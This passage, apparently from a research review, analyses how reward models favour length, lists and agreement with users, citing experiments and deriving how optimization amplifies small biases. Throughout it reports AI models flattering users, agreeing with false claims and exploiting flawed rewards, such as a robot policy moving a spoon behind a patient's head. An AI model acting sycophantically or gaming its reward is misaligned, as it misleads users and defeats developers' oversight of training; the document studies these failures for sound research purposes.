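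In this experiment, every pair that was informative about lists favored them, and the other 99% contained no lists and so could not contradict that preference. A reward model that fit the labels perfectly would have preferred the list in almost every test pair, so the result does not show a reward model exaggerating a small preference. It does show that a reward model can learn a formatting preference from very few examples, and that a large amount of unrelated data does not dilute it. If one group of raters in a large project likes lists, and no other group sees pairs that differ in this way, that group determines how the reward model treats lists.

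The 57.5% win rate for bold text in a reward model trained on none is a further complication. With 200 pairs, it is about two standard errors above an even split, so it could be due to chance. But the reward model started out as a chatbot that favored bold text, and it may have kept some of that preference.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to length and sycophancy and added human judges. It also covered structure (mainly lists), jargon and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o took answers to 100 questions, rewrote each one to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. Comparing two rewritten answers keeps the general effects of rewriting from favoring either one.

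Four reward models scored the pairs, two built on Gemma with 2 and 27 billion parameters and two built on Llama with 3 and 8 billion. All four were trained on the same Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. Paid online workers did this for every feature except vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because the questions were technical.

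The paper's skew rate is how often a model chooses the answer with more of the feature. Its miscalibration rate is how often the model disagrees with the human majority, not how accurate the model's probabilities are. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while the judges chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the judges. The models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, about 41% for sycophancy and about 13% for structure, where models and people both strongly preferred the structured answer. The average disagreement rate over the five features was 39.4%.

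On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with the judges' choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify subtle artifacts in their training data. However, both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, and the judges did not label the Skywork data. The gap could result from exaggeration, or from a difference in taste between the judges and whoever labeled the training data.

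The researchers also examined 2,500 of the training pairs, and the results fit the exaggeration view for lists but not for jargon. When only one answer was structured as a list, the training labels favored it 65.5% of the time, while the reward models chose it in 89.5% of test pairs. Exaggeration could produce that increase. When only one answer contained jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time, which is more often than the reward models did. The models therefore didn't exaggerate the preference for jargon in their training data, but the new judges liked jargon much less.

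The preference for length is harder to explain. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judges' choices, and the judges mostly chose the shorter answer. The labels therefore apparently didn't favor longer answers overall, so the reward models had no such preference to exaggerate, yet they scored longer answers higher. They may instead have inherited this preference from the language models they were built from, or they may have learned to reward features that usually come with length and then found those features in padded text.

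Bharadwaj and colleagues report only averages over the four reward models, so their results can't show whether the 27-billion-parameter model relied on these features less than the 2-billion-parameter one.

### Agreement in reward models and in language-model judges

For sycophancy, the human judges chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three commercial chatbots used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with chatbots like these would bias the labels toward agreement, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn the bias.

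Although the rates were similar, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 41% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. But the people also disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a clear majority, while three coin flips all match 25% of the time. (The comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer.) With so little agreement among the judges, even a reward model that predicted people's choices as well as possible would often disagree with a two-to-one majority.

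The test was also mild. The prompts contained opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and GPT-4o's instructions for the rewrite were to validate the user without going over the top. A reward model could pass this test and still prefer an answer that endorses a false claim.

### A general rule and memorized exceptions

When a reward model relies on a rule such as "longer is better", it has to do something about the training pairs that break the rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated what happens to them. They used two datasets: PRISM, with 58,000 pairs from users in 38 countries, and 137,000 pairs from the English part of Community Alignment. On each dataset they trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, each time leaving out a different set of users, so that every pair was in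 the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. A pair's memorization score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen answer wins}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen answer wins}) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

If models trained on the pair give the chosen answer a 90% chance, and models trained without it give that answer a 30% chance, the score is 0.6. The models could not have predicted this choice from the rest of the data, so those trained on the pair memorized it.

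Pairs in which the user had chosen the longer or more complex answer tended to have low scores, because the models predicted these choices well without having seen them. Pairs in which the user had chosen the shorter answer tended to have high scores. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized group included chosen answers of only one word. The models had learned to favor length in general and then memorized individual cases in which the user chose the shorter answer. To measure how much each feature mattered, Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a second model that predicted the reward models' performance from features of the answers. Length and complexity contributed about twice as much to its predictions for unseen pairs as for pairs seen in training.

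The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how the datasets were collected. PRISM's answers come from 21 chatbots, and the strongest predictor of performance was which chatbot wrote each answer. The reward models had apparently learned to recognize the style of chatbots that users liked. In Community Alignment, performance dropped on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom the project recruited in a separate second wave. Neither pattern would help a reward model judge answers from a new chatbot or predict the choices of a new group of people.

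The three sycophancy features together contributed about a tenth as much as length and complexity did on unseen pairs. The result for one of them, accepting the user's framing without question, is evidence against the exaggeration view. When only the chosen answer accepted the framing, the reward models were less likely to predict that it would win, so they had not learned a general rule that users prefer to have their framing accepted.

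These are associations found by a second model, which explained 38% to 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs. Each estimate for an unseen pair rests on only five reward models. The researchers trained for three passes over the data to study memorization, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model had similar overall results. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs.

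A model trained for three passes over 58,000 pairs can memorize the exceptions to the length rule and still keep the rule. Wang and colleagues' reward models saw each pair only once, so they could not do this, and their correlation with length declined.

### Accurate rewards that failed in new situations

Length and agreement are hard to study partly because nobody knows the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this problem by using simulated robots, whose true reward is a known formula. They trained small reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, then trained policies on the learned rewards. The comparisons were labeled using the formula, so there was no rater bias.

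In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model had learned to reward a low signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a small distance. The signed difference becomes negative when the spoon passes the mouth, but almost every movement in the data approached from the front, where the two quantities agree. The reward model therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon behind the head.

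In a second task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model's held-out accuracy was 92.8%, but the policy succeeded about 1% of the time. Tien and colleagues tried adding comparisons, enlarging the reward model, using error-free labels and removing irrelevant inputs, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Performance improved greatly once they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. The existing inputs, such as position and force, already contained enough information to detect a scratch, but the reward model never learned to combine them.

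Held-out accuracy could be misleading. In the experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

These networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so their failure to recognize a scratch is weak evidence about a language model with billions of parameters, which may already be able to recognize a valid proof. The feeding task is the more troubling comparison because its reward model was nearly perfect on the situations in its data, and nothing in that data would have led a larger network to learn the correct formula instead of the wrong one.

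### Rare comparisons and missing ones

The two robot tasks failed for different reasons, and only the first failure was an estimation error. In the scratching task, the reward model could not recognize success, so it relied on features that usually came with it. This is the noisy quality estimate from the worked example, and it should fade as reward models get better at recognizing quality. In the feeding task, the data almost never separated the right feature from the wrong one, and more comparisons from the same source would have repeated the ambiguity. This error isn't rater bias either, since raters might well have preferred the spoon at the mouth if anyone had shown them the alternative.

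In ordinary preference data, the shorter answer wins fairly often. It won more than a third of the comparisons in each of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, so a reward model trained on any of them has thousands of counterexamples to the rule that longer is better. If the model still follows that rule, the likely reason is that it hasn't yet learned to detect what made those shorter answers better, and more varied data or a stronger network should help. This matches the decline that Wang and colleagues measured. The same reasoning doesn't apply to lengths outside the range of the data. If no answer in the dataset runs past 1,000 words, the reward model can't learn from it at what point beyond that readers lose patience, however many comparisons it contains.

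Agreement is closer to the feeding task, because users are usually right or say things that no one can check. Suppose one comparison in 500 sets a correction against an answer that endorses a false claim. A dataset of 20,000 comparisons then contains 40 such pairs, and a reward model trained on it will score endorsements of false claims mostly by how agreement fared in the other comparisons. A dataset of 2 million contains 4,000, which may be enough to learn how these raters treat false claims in particular. More data helps if the informative pairs are rare but not absent, though it is an inefficient way to get them. Zhang and colleagues needed no more than 100 pairs to shift a reward model's preference for lists by 20 points. However, a list is much easier to detect than a falsehood, and the 4,000 pairs would be noise to a reward model that can't detect which users are wrong.

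## Whether larger reward models favour length and agreement less

When a developer trains a larger reward model on the same comparisons, the three views predict that the model's preference for length or agreement will fall toward zero, stay the same, or fall and then level off, respectively.

Researchers have measured sycophancy by model size since 2022, but mostly in policies, and some of those policies had no reward model at all.

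### Early results on policies

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), a much-cited early paper from Anthropic, found that larger policies, up to 52 billion parameters, took the user's side more often. Each prompt gave the model a short biography of a user, followed by a question of opinion. In one example, a language researcher called Alice says recent progress in her field has been remarkable, then asks whether most of its recent research is on the wrong track. A sycophantic model answers that it isn't.

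The amount of reinforcement learning made little difference to sycophancy. Policies that had received none were about as sycophantic as others of the same size, and 1,000 steps changed the rate by less than 5%, even though the reward model favoured agreement. Perez and colleagues suggested that policies could have learned sycophancy in pretraining, because people on forums such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views.

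The reward model used to train the 52-billion-parameter policy was the same size. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning the policy became more likely to defer to users' wrong answers and to echo their opinions of a text, though its tendency to repeat false attributions showed no clear trend. A reward model of that size could therefore still encourage some forms of sycophancy, but results from one size can't show whether a smaller one would have encouraged them more.

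Agreement with the user also rose with policy size in Google's PaLM models. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the models on three of Anthropic's question sets. They found that agreement increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised the smallest model's rate by 26.0%. Neither pretraining nor instruction tuning uses a reward model, so these results are not evidence about how reward models change with size.

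Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, but they suggested in a footnote that a larger model may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that can't work this out can't reliably side with the user, even if it tends to agree with people.

This explanation doesn't cover their second test, which used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no opinion was stated, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected these sums almost every time. When a self-described mathematics professor endorsed the sum, models of every size tended to agree, though all but the smallest could evidently identify it as false.

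OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, behaved differently. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of Anthropic's question sets on several OpenAI models. It seemed odd to nostalgebraist that a base model would be so sure that the assistant in a dialogue shares the user's opinions. The base model davinci took the user's side 53.7% of the time and its successor davinci-002 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A commenter from OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic, including text-davinci-002, while the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

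Anthropic had counted how often the agreeing option was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. One of the Anthropic researchers wondered whether this difference mattered, since counting can make a slight preference look strong, as it does for reward models. But nostalgebraist got very similar results with Anthropic's measure. Matching the wording of Anthropic's prompt moved the rates by only a few points, and in different directions for different models. The remaining gap may come from what each company used for pretraining, but nobody in the discussion could establish this.

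### Later results on policies and judges

More recent studies have often found that larger models are less sycophantic, at least when questions have correct answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares models' accuracy when the user offers a correct opinion, an incorrect one or none. Sycophancy fell as model size increased, and larger models kept their correct answers more reliably, but every model was still least accurate when the user was wrong. Larger models also tended to gain more confidence under pressure, including when they switched away from a correct answer.

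*SycoPhantasy* (2026) is closer to the subject of reward models because its models assign scores. Small models that process both images and text rated fantasy characters, and larger models were much less sycophantic (the correlation between size and sycophancy was −0.96). The reported p-value of 0.002 is consistent with a sample of about six models. A second measure, how far the scores departed from the visual evidence, had a weaker correlation with size of −0.74, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The paper suggests that small models may give high scores as a safe default, but also that larger models may have been trained on more examples of honest criticism. If the second explanation is right, the decline would be an effect of data as much as of size.

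The old and new results don't necessarily conflict. Opinion questions have no correct answer, and a more capable model is better at inferring what the user thinks. On factual questions, it is more likely to know the answer. Greater capability could therefore raise sycophancy on opinion questions and lower it on factual ones, even if the model is no more or less inclined to agree. Shapira and colleagues still say that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, citing Perez and Wei among their sources. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the trends depend on the setting and listing model family, preference data and evaluation design as possible confounds.

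A policy's knowledge also affects how much harm a biased reward model can do. Shapira and colleagues show that when each answer either agrees with a false belief or doesn't, the change in the agreement rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting policy's probability of agreeing. If the reward doubles the odds of agreement, a policy that starts at 50% agreement ends at 67%, while one that starts at 2% ends at about 4%. A developer who moves to a larger policy could therefore see sycophancy decline even though the reward model still favors agreement as much as before.

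### Agreement in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models directly in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the top of a reward model leaderboard, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, are the useful pair for comparing sizes, because they share a training pipeline and start from language models of the same family.

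The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning. Each reward model first scored the answers without any hint, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a correct or incorrect answer, and had the reward model score the answers again.

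| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user (%) | Agrees with a correct user (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 72.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 58.5 |

The larger Skywork-Qwen model favoured agreement with wrong users almost 50% less often than the smaller one. Its rate was lower on all four benchmarks. The gap was widest in mathematics (25.2% against 59.6%) and narrowest on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (21.9% against 34.6%). The two models had the same kind of training, so this is the best available evidence that larger reward models reward agreement with false claims less.

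The larger model agreed with correct users more often, so it did not simply become less agreeable. A reward model that ignored the user's suggestion would always agree with correct users and never with wrong ones, for an average agreement rate of 50%. The two models average 63.6% and 59.8%. Most of the improvement was in distinguishing correct users from wrong ones, as the estimation-error view predicts for a network that has become better at judging quality.

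The same two models also differ in position bias. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer among positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation was 17.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger one. It was also lower for the larger model on two of the other three benchmarks, and slightly higher on MMLU, where both values were small. Raters have little reason to prefer the correct answer in a particular position, so this bias looks like estimation error rather than a preference learned from them. It shrank by roughly as much as agreement with wrong users did.

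This is not a general rule about size once the other two modern models are included. AllenAI-Llama-8B is more than ten times as large as Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, yet it agreed with wrong users more often. It also differs from Skywork-Llama-8B by 27.5 percentage points, although both have 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1 family. The Skywork-Qwen pair differs by only 19.4 points. A developer's training choices can evidently matter more than a thirteenfold increase in size.

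AllenAI-Llama-8B seems to defer to users generally. On questions it got wrong without help, it accepted a user's correct suggestion between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and no other model came close on most of them. This deference is useful if users tend to be right more often than the reward model, but it is a problem on the questions in the table, where the model had already ranked the right answer first.

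Even for the matched pair, two sizes can't show where the decline ends. The remaining 23.7% could be a floor set by the raters, or could fall further at 80 billion parameters. The natural way to find out would be to compare these rates with the labels in the training data, which Fein and colleagues did not do. The questions also have known answers, so the test doesn't cover the moral claims on which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters most strongly preferred agreement.

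### Different questions for each model

Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly. They had a good reason, since following the user may be sensible when a model can't answer correctly itself. But the filter gives each model a different set of questions, and the differences depend on model size.

A weak model gets a larger share of its correct answers by luck. Suppose a small model can solve 40% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. It will get 55% right, and more than a quarter of those will be lucky guesses. A large model that can solve 80% will get 85% right, with only about one lucky guess in 17. Now suppose both models switch to a user's wrong answer on 20% of the questions they can solve and on 90% of their lucky guesses. The small model will abandon 39% of its correct answers and the large model 24%, even though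 both switch equally often on the questions they can solve.

These invented figures are close to the measured 43.1% and 23.7%. The table also contains a sign that luck played some part. When the user endorsed the answer that the reward model had already ranked first, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B switched to a different answer 16% of the time, DeBERTa 40% and the 8-billion-parameter model 4%. If a model stops ranking a correct answer first after the user endorses it, its original ranking was probably unreliable.

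The filter could also work in the other direction, because the larger model's set includes harder questions that the smaller one failed, and the larger model may be less sure of those answers. Testing both models only on questions that both answered correctly would remove this difference. Researchers could also reduce the effect of lucky answers by requiring each model to choose the correct answer under several wordings, or by a clear margin. The fall in agreement is probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until someone reports such a comparison.

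### Length preferences that changed sign

Mathematics problems are useful for testing the effect of length because a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, 100 times. For each problem, they took one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Each reward model had to choose between the correct and incorrect solutions, once with the concise correct solution and once with the expanded one. If length had no effect, accuracy would be the same in both cases.

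The last column of the table shows the correlation between each model's scores and answer length in a separate test on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise answer (%) | Accuracy with verbose answer (%) | Difference | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | 0.47 |
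| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | 0.27 |

DeBERTa has the traditional length bias. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the shorter, incorrect solution to the verbose correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct solution was concise. A reader may well dislike the padding, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer a wrong answer to it. (If the expansion introduced mistakes into some of the solutions, part of the drop would be deserved.)

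The old model prefers long answers, while all four new ones penalise length, which a test only for a preference for long answers would miss. This change of sign counts against the idea that reward models are converging on the right treatment of length, because fading estimation error should bring the preference closer to zero, not carry it well past. Three of the four new models share a training pipeline, so they are not independent cases, but the fourth, AllenAI's, has the largest penalty.

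In the earlier worked example, the learned weight on length was the rater bias $w$ plus a positive amount from shortcut learning. If longer answers are better on average, the learned weight can be negative only if $w$ is negative. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. In the example's terms, the developers overcorrected and made $w$ negative.

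If $w$ is negative, a better network would make the problem worse. Suppose $w = -0.1$ and the correlation between length and quality is 0.4, as before. At a noise variance of 1, shortcut learning adds 0.217, so the model slightly favors length, with a weight of 0.117. The weight falls to −0.057 at a noise variance of 0.1, and to −0.1 with perfect judgment of quality. At some intermediate size the weight would be zero, and the reward model would look unbiased only because two errors happened to cancel.

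Another possibility is that the best answers in the curated data tended to be short. The network could then have learned to favour short answers as a shortcut, and the length penalty should fade as the network improves. The Skywork-Qwen pair shows no sign of this, with a penalty of 11.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 13.9 at 8 billion. These figures are too close, and accuracy is too indirect a measure of the underlying weight, to show that the penalty grows with size. But it didn't shrink, even though the same increase in size nearly halved agreement with wrong users.

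The results for the same pair differ on RewardBench 2. Scores there correlate positively with answer length for every model, but the correlation is lower for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of reward models trained on forum votes. However, these answers are not matched for quality, and longer ones may deserve higher scores. The correlation mostly disappears among answers to the same prompt. For 64 answers to each of 512 general requests, it averaged 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.07 for the larger one. A reward model can thus score long answers higher in general and still penalize padding.

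Modern reward models of similar size can also favor length if their training data do. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7 and 9 billion parameters on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH data. The 7-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen2.5, agreed with raters 80.7% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 56.9% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The 9-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma 2, agreed with them 80.9% and 47.6% of the time, respectively. Raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so these rates imply that the models chose it in about 65% and 69%. Some of the excess over 58% may come from rounding to yes-or-no choices, but neither model shows a general aversion to length.

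The range of lengths tested also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes declined slightly. The GSM8K test compares answers of roughly 180 and 480 words, both well beyond that point. A reward model could therefore favor length among short answers and penalize it among long ones, and a test of only one range would miss the other preference.

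### A correction that works for length but not for agreement

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, just before it computes the score. The researchers averaged these lists for verbose answers and for concise ones, and took the direction $\mathbf{p}$ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each answer's list that lay along that direction:

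$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The final layer computes the score from what is left. This correction is linear, so it can work only if the model represents the feature mostly along one direction.

The correction largely removed the length bias. DeBERTa's 34-point advantage for verbose solutions shrank to less than one point. AllenAI-Llama-8B's 25-point penalty shrank to about six points, and the penalties of both Skywork-Qwen models shrank to about three. Skywork-Llama-8B improved least, from 7.5 points to 5.5. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, though almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

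The same method failed for agreement, because it also removed useful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the model's acceptance of correct suggestions, on questions it had failed without help, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, the method raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong users from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered its acceptance of correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%.

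A further experiment helps explain the failure. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish two kinds of answer using the reward model's internal numbers, and scored them by how often they ranked a random pair correctly, where guessing would score 50%. In the four newer models, a classifier could separate verbose from concise answers more than 99% of the time. Separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one was much harder, with scores between 49% and 77% across the five models. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest score, 77%, compared with 57% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. This is consistent with the larger model having begun to distinguish the two cases, but neither model represents the difference clearly enough for a simple correction to use.

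The experiments don't show that length bias is a superficial estimation error and sycophancy a deeper bias learned from raters. Whether a linear correction works depends on how a reward model represents a feature, not on why the model learned to reward it. In the worked example, subtracting the effect of length removes both the rater bias and the shortcut. The correction also reduced both DeBERTa's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones, which probably have different causes.

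The failure for agreement is equally ambiguous. Users are often right, so the reward model would link agreement with correctness whether raters enjoyed flattery or the network merely used agreement as a clue. The two biases may also be less distinct than these results suggest. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which length and sycophancy exploits occupied nearly the same regions of a reward model's internal space. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also worked on the other, and a policy that learned one exploit also used the other more.

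## Whether a small remaining bias still matters under optimization

Suppose a larger reward model still favors length, but only slightly. If its reward rises by 0.1 per standard deviation of length, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival has a 52.5% chance of winning. A developer would need about 1,600 such comparisons to distinguish that rate from 50%. Whether a bias this small still matters depends on how far training can push the policy toward longer answers.

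### How far a small weight moves the policy

Take the starting policy's answers to one prompt, and let $L$ be their length, measured from its average. Suppose $L$ is normally distributed with variance $v$ and is independent of everything else the reward model rewards. The learned reward is $wL$ plus those other terms. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the new distribution of length is proportional to

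$$\exp\Big(-\frac{L^2}{2v} + \frac{wL}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{(L - wv/\beta)^2}{2v}\Big)$$

This is the original bell curve shifted by $wv/\beta$. With $w = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, average length rises by one standard deviation at $\beta = 0.1$ and by five at $\beta = 0.02$. In the second case, the typical answer is longer than all but about three in ten million of the original answers.

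More comparisons from the same raters would not prevent this. If they reduced the uncertainty in the estimate $w = 0.1$ from $\pm 0.05$ to $\pm 0.005$, the predicted shift at $\beta = 0.02$ would still be $5$, with its uncertainty reduced from $\pm 2.5$ to $\pm 0.25$.

The formula describes training that reaches its optimum, but best-of-N sampling optimizes the reward much less. Suppose the learned reward is $q + 0.1L$, where quality $q$ and length $L$ are independent and each has variance 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a reward about 3.2 standard deviations above average, almost entirely because of its quality. Its length is only about 0.3 standard deviations above average.

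Longer answers may also be acceptable if quality improves enough. In the same example, training moves average quality ten times as far as average length. The balance is worse if the policy's answers to a prompt differ much less in quality than in length, as they might when the policy is already good. Suppose the variance of quality is 0.1 and that of length is still 1, so that both averages rise by $0.1/\beta$. Suppose also that the developer values an answer at $q - L^2/2$, because padding and missing detail both hurt readers in ways the reward model overlooks. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ then changes the average value by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the largest possible gain. At $\beta = 0.05$ the change is $2 - 2 = 0$, and at $\beta = 0.02$ it is $5 - 12.5 = -7.5$. The gain grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ and the loss in proportion to its square, so the average value rises and falls in the same way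 as the best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues fitted.

Length can also rise because better answers tend to be longer. If length and quality have covariance $c$ in the policy's answers and quality has weight 1, average length rises by $(wv + c)/\beta$. With $w = 0.1$, $v = 1$, $c = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, length rises by five standard deviations, but an unbiased reward would still have raised it by four. A developer therefore can't measure the bias from the increase in length alone.

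### When training raises agreement

An answer either agrees with a false belief or doesn't, so a bell curve is a poor description of agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that needs no such assumption. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that agree with the user's false belief and 0 for the rest. In the notation used here, KL-penalized training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

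Optimization makes the policy agree more often exactly when $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), this reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score $r$. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the raters' mean log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one determine which average is higher, so a bias in the labels passes through the reward model into the policy.

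Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which a few high-scoring corrections reverse the effect of training. The danger is clearer when a few agreeing answers score highest instead. Suppose half of the policy's answers correct the user, and all of them score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of them score 0 while 10% score 3. A random correction beats a random agreeing answer 90% of the time, so the reward model would look good on test pairs, but strong optimization would favor the agreeing answers that score 3.

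| $\beta$ | Agreement after training (%) | Penalty needed to keep agreement at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 52 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 0.86 |

Mild training makes this policy less sycophantic, but stronger training makes it much more sycophantic. Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness, because a larger sample is more likely to include a high-scoring answer that agrees with the user. One answer in 20 is of this kind, so at least one appears in 56% of samples of 16 and 96% of samples of 64.

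The last column of the table applies the correction that Shapira and colleagues propose, which subtracts a fixed penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, or zero if that is negative. They prove that this correction produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have reached, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. In the example, a developer who looked only at average scores would have set no penalty, since answers that correct the belief score 0.7 points higher on average. The right penalty changes with $\beta$, so one chosen for a mild training run would be too small for a longer one.

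Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. It requires a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user's mistake. They warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The correction also leaves the starting policy's sycophancy in place.

They did measure how often reward models favor agreement with the user. Their prompts used questions from tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and in each prompt the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's earlier one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

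That share was similar for all three reward models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger public reward model does not by itself reduce the problem. But the three models also differ in architecture and training data, so they are weaker evidence about size than the matched Skywork-Qwen pair, where the larger model agreed with wrong users far less often. The measure also counts any positive difference, however small. Answers written to support someone probably also sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this or for length.

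They next tested whether these differences predict the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher on average, then used best-of-N sampling with a separate policy that had received no instructions to agree or correct. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden both changes. A version of this policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but it was an existing public model, so its behavior is weaker evidence about the three reward models they had measured.

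The theory does not explain why raters would favor agreement with a falsehood. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. A developer could test this by having independent raters label the same answers.

### Errors that an ensemble shares

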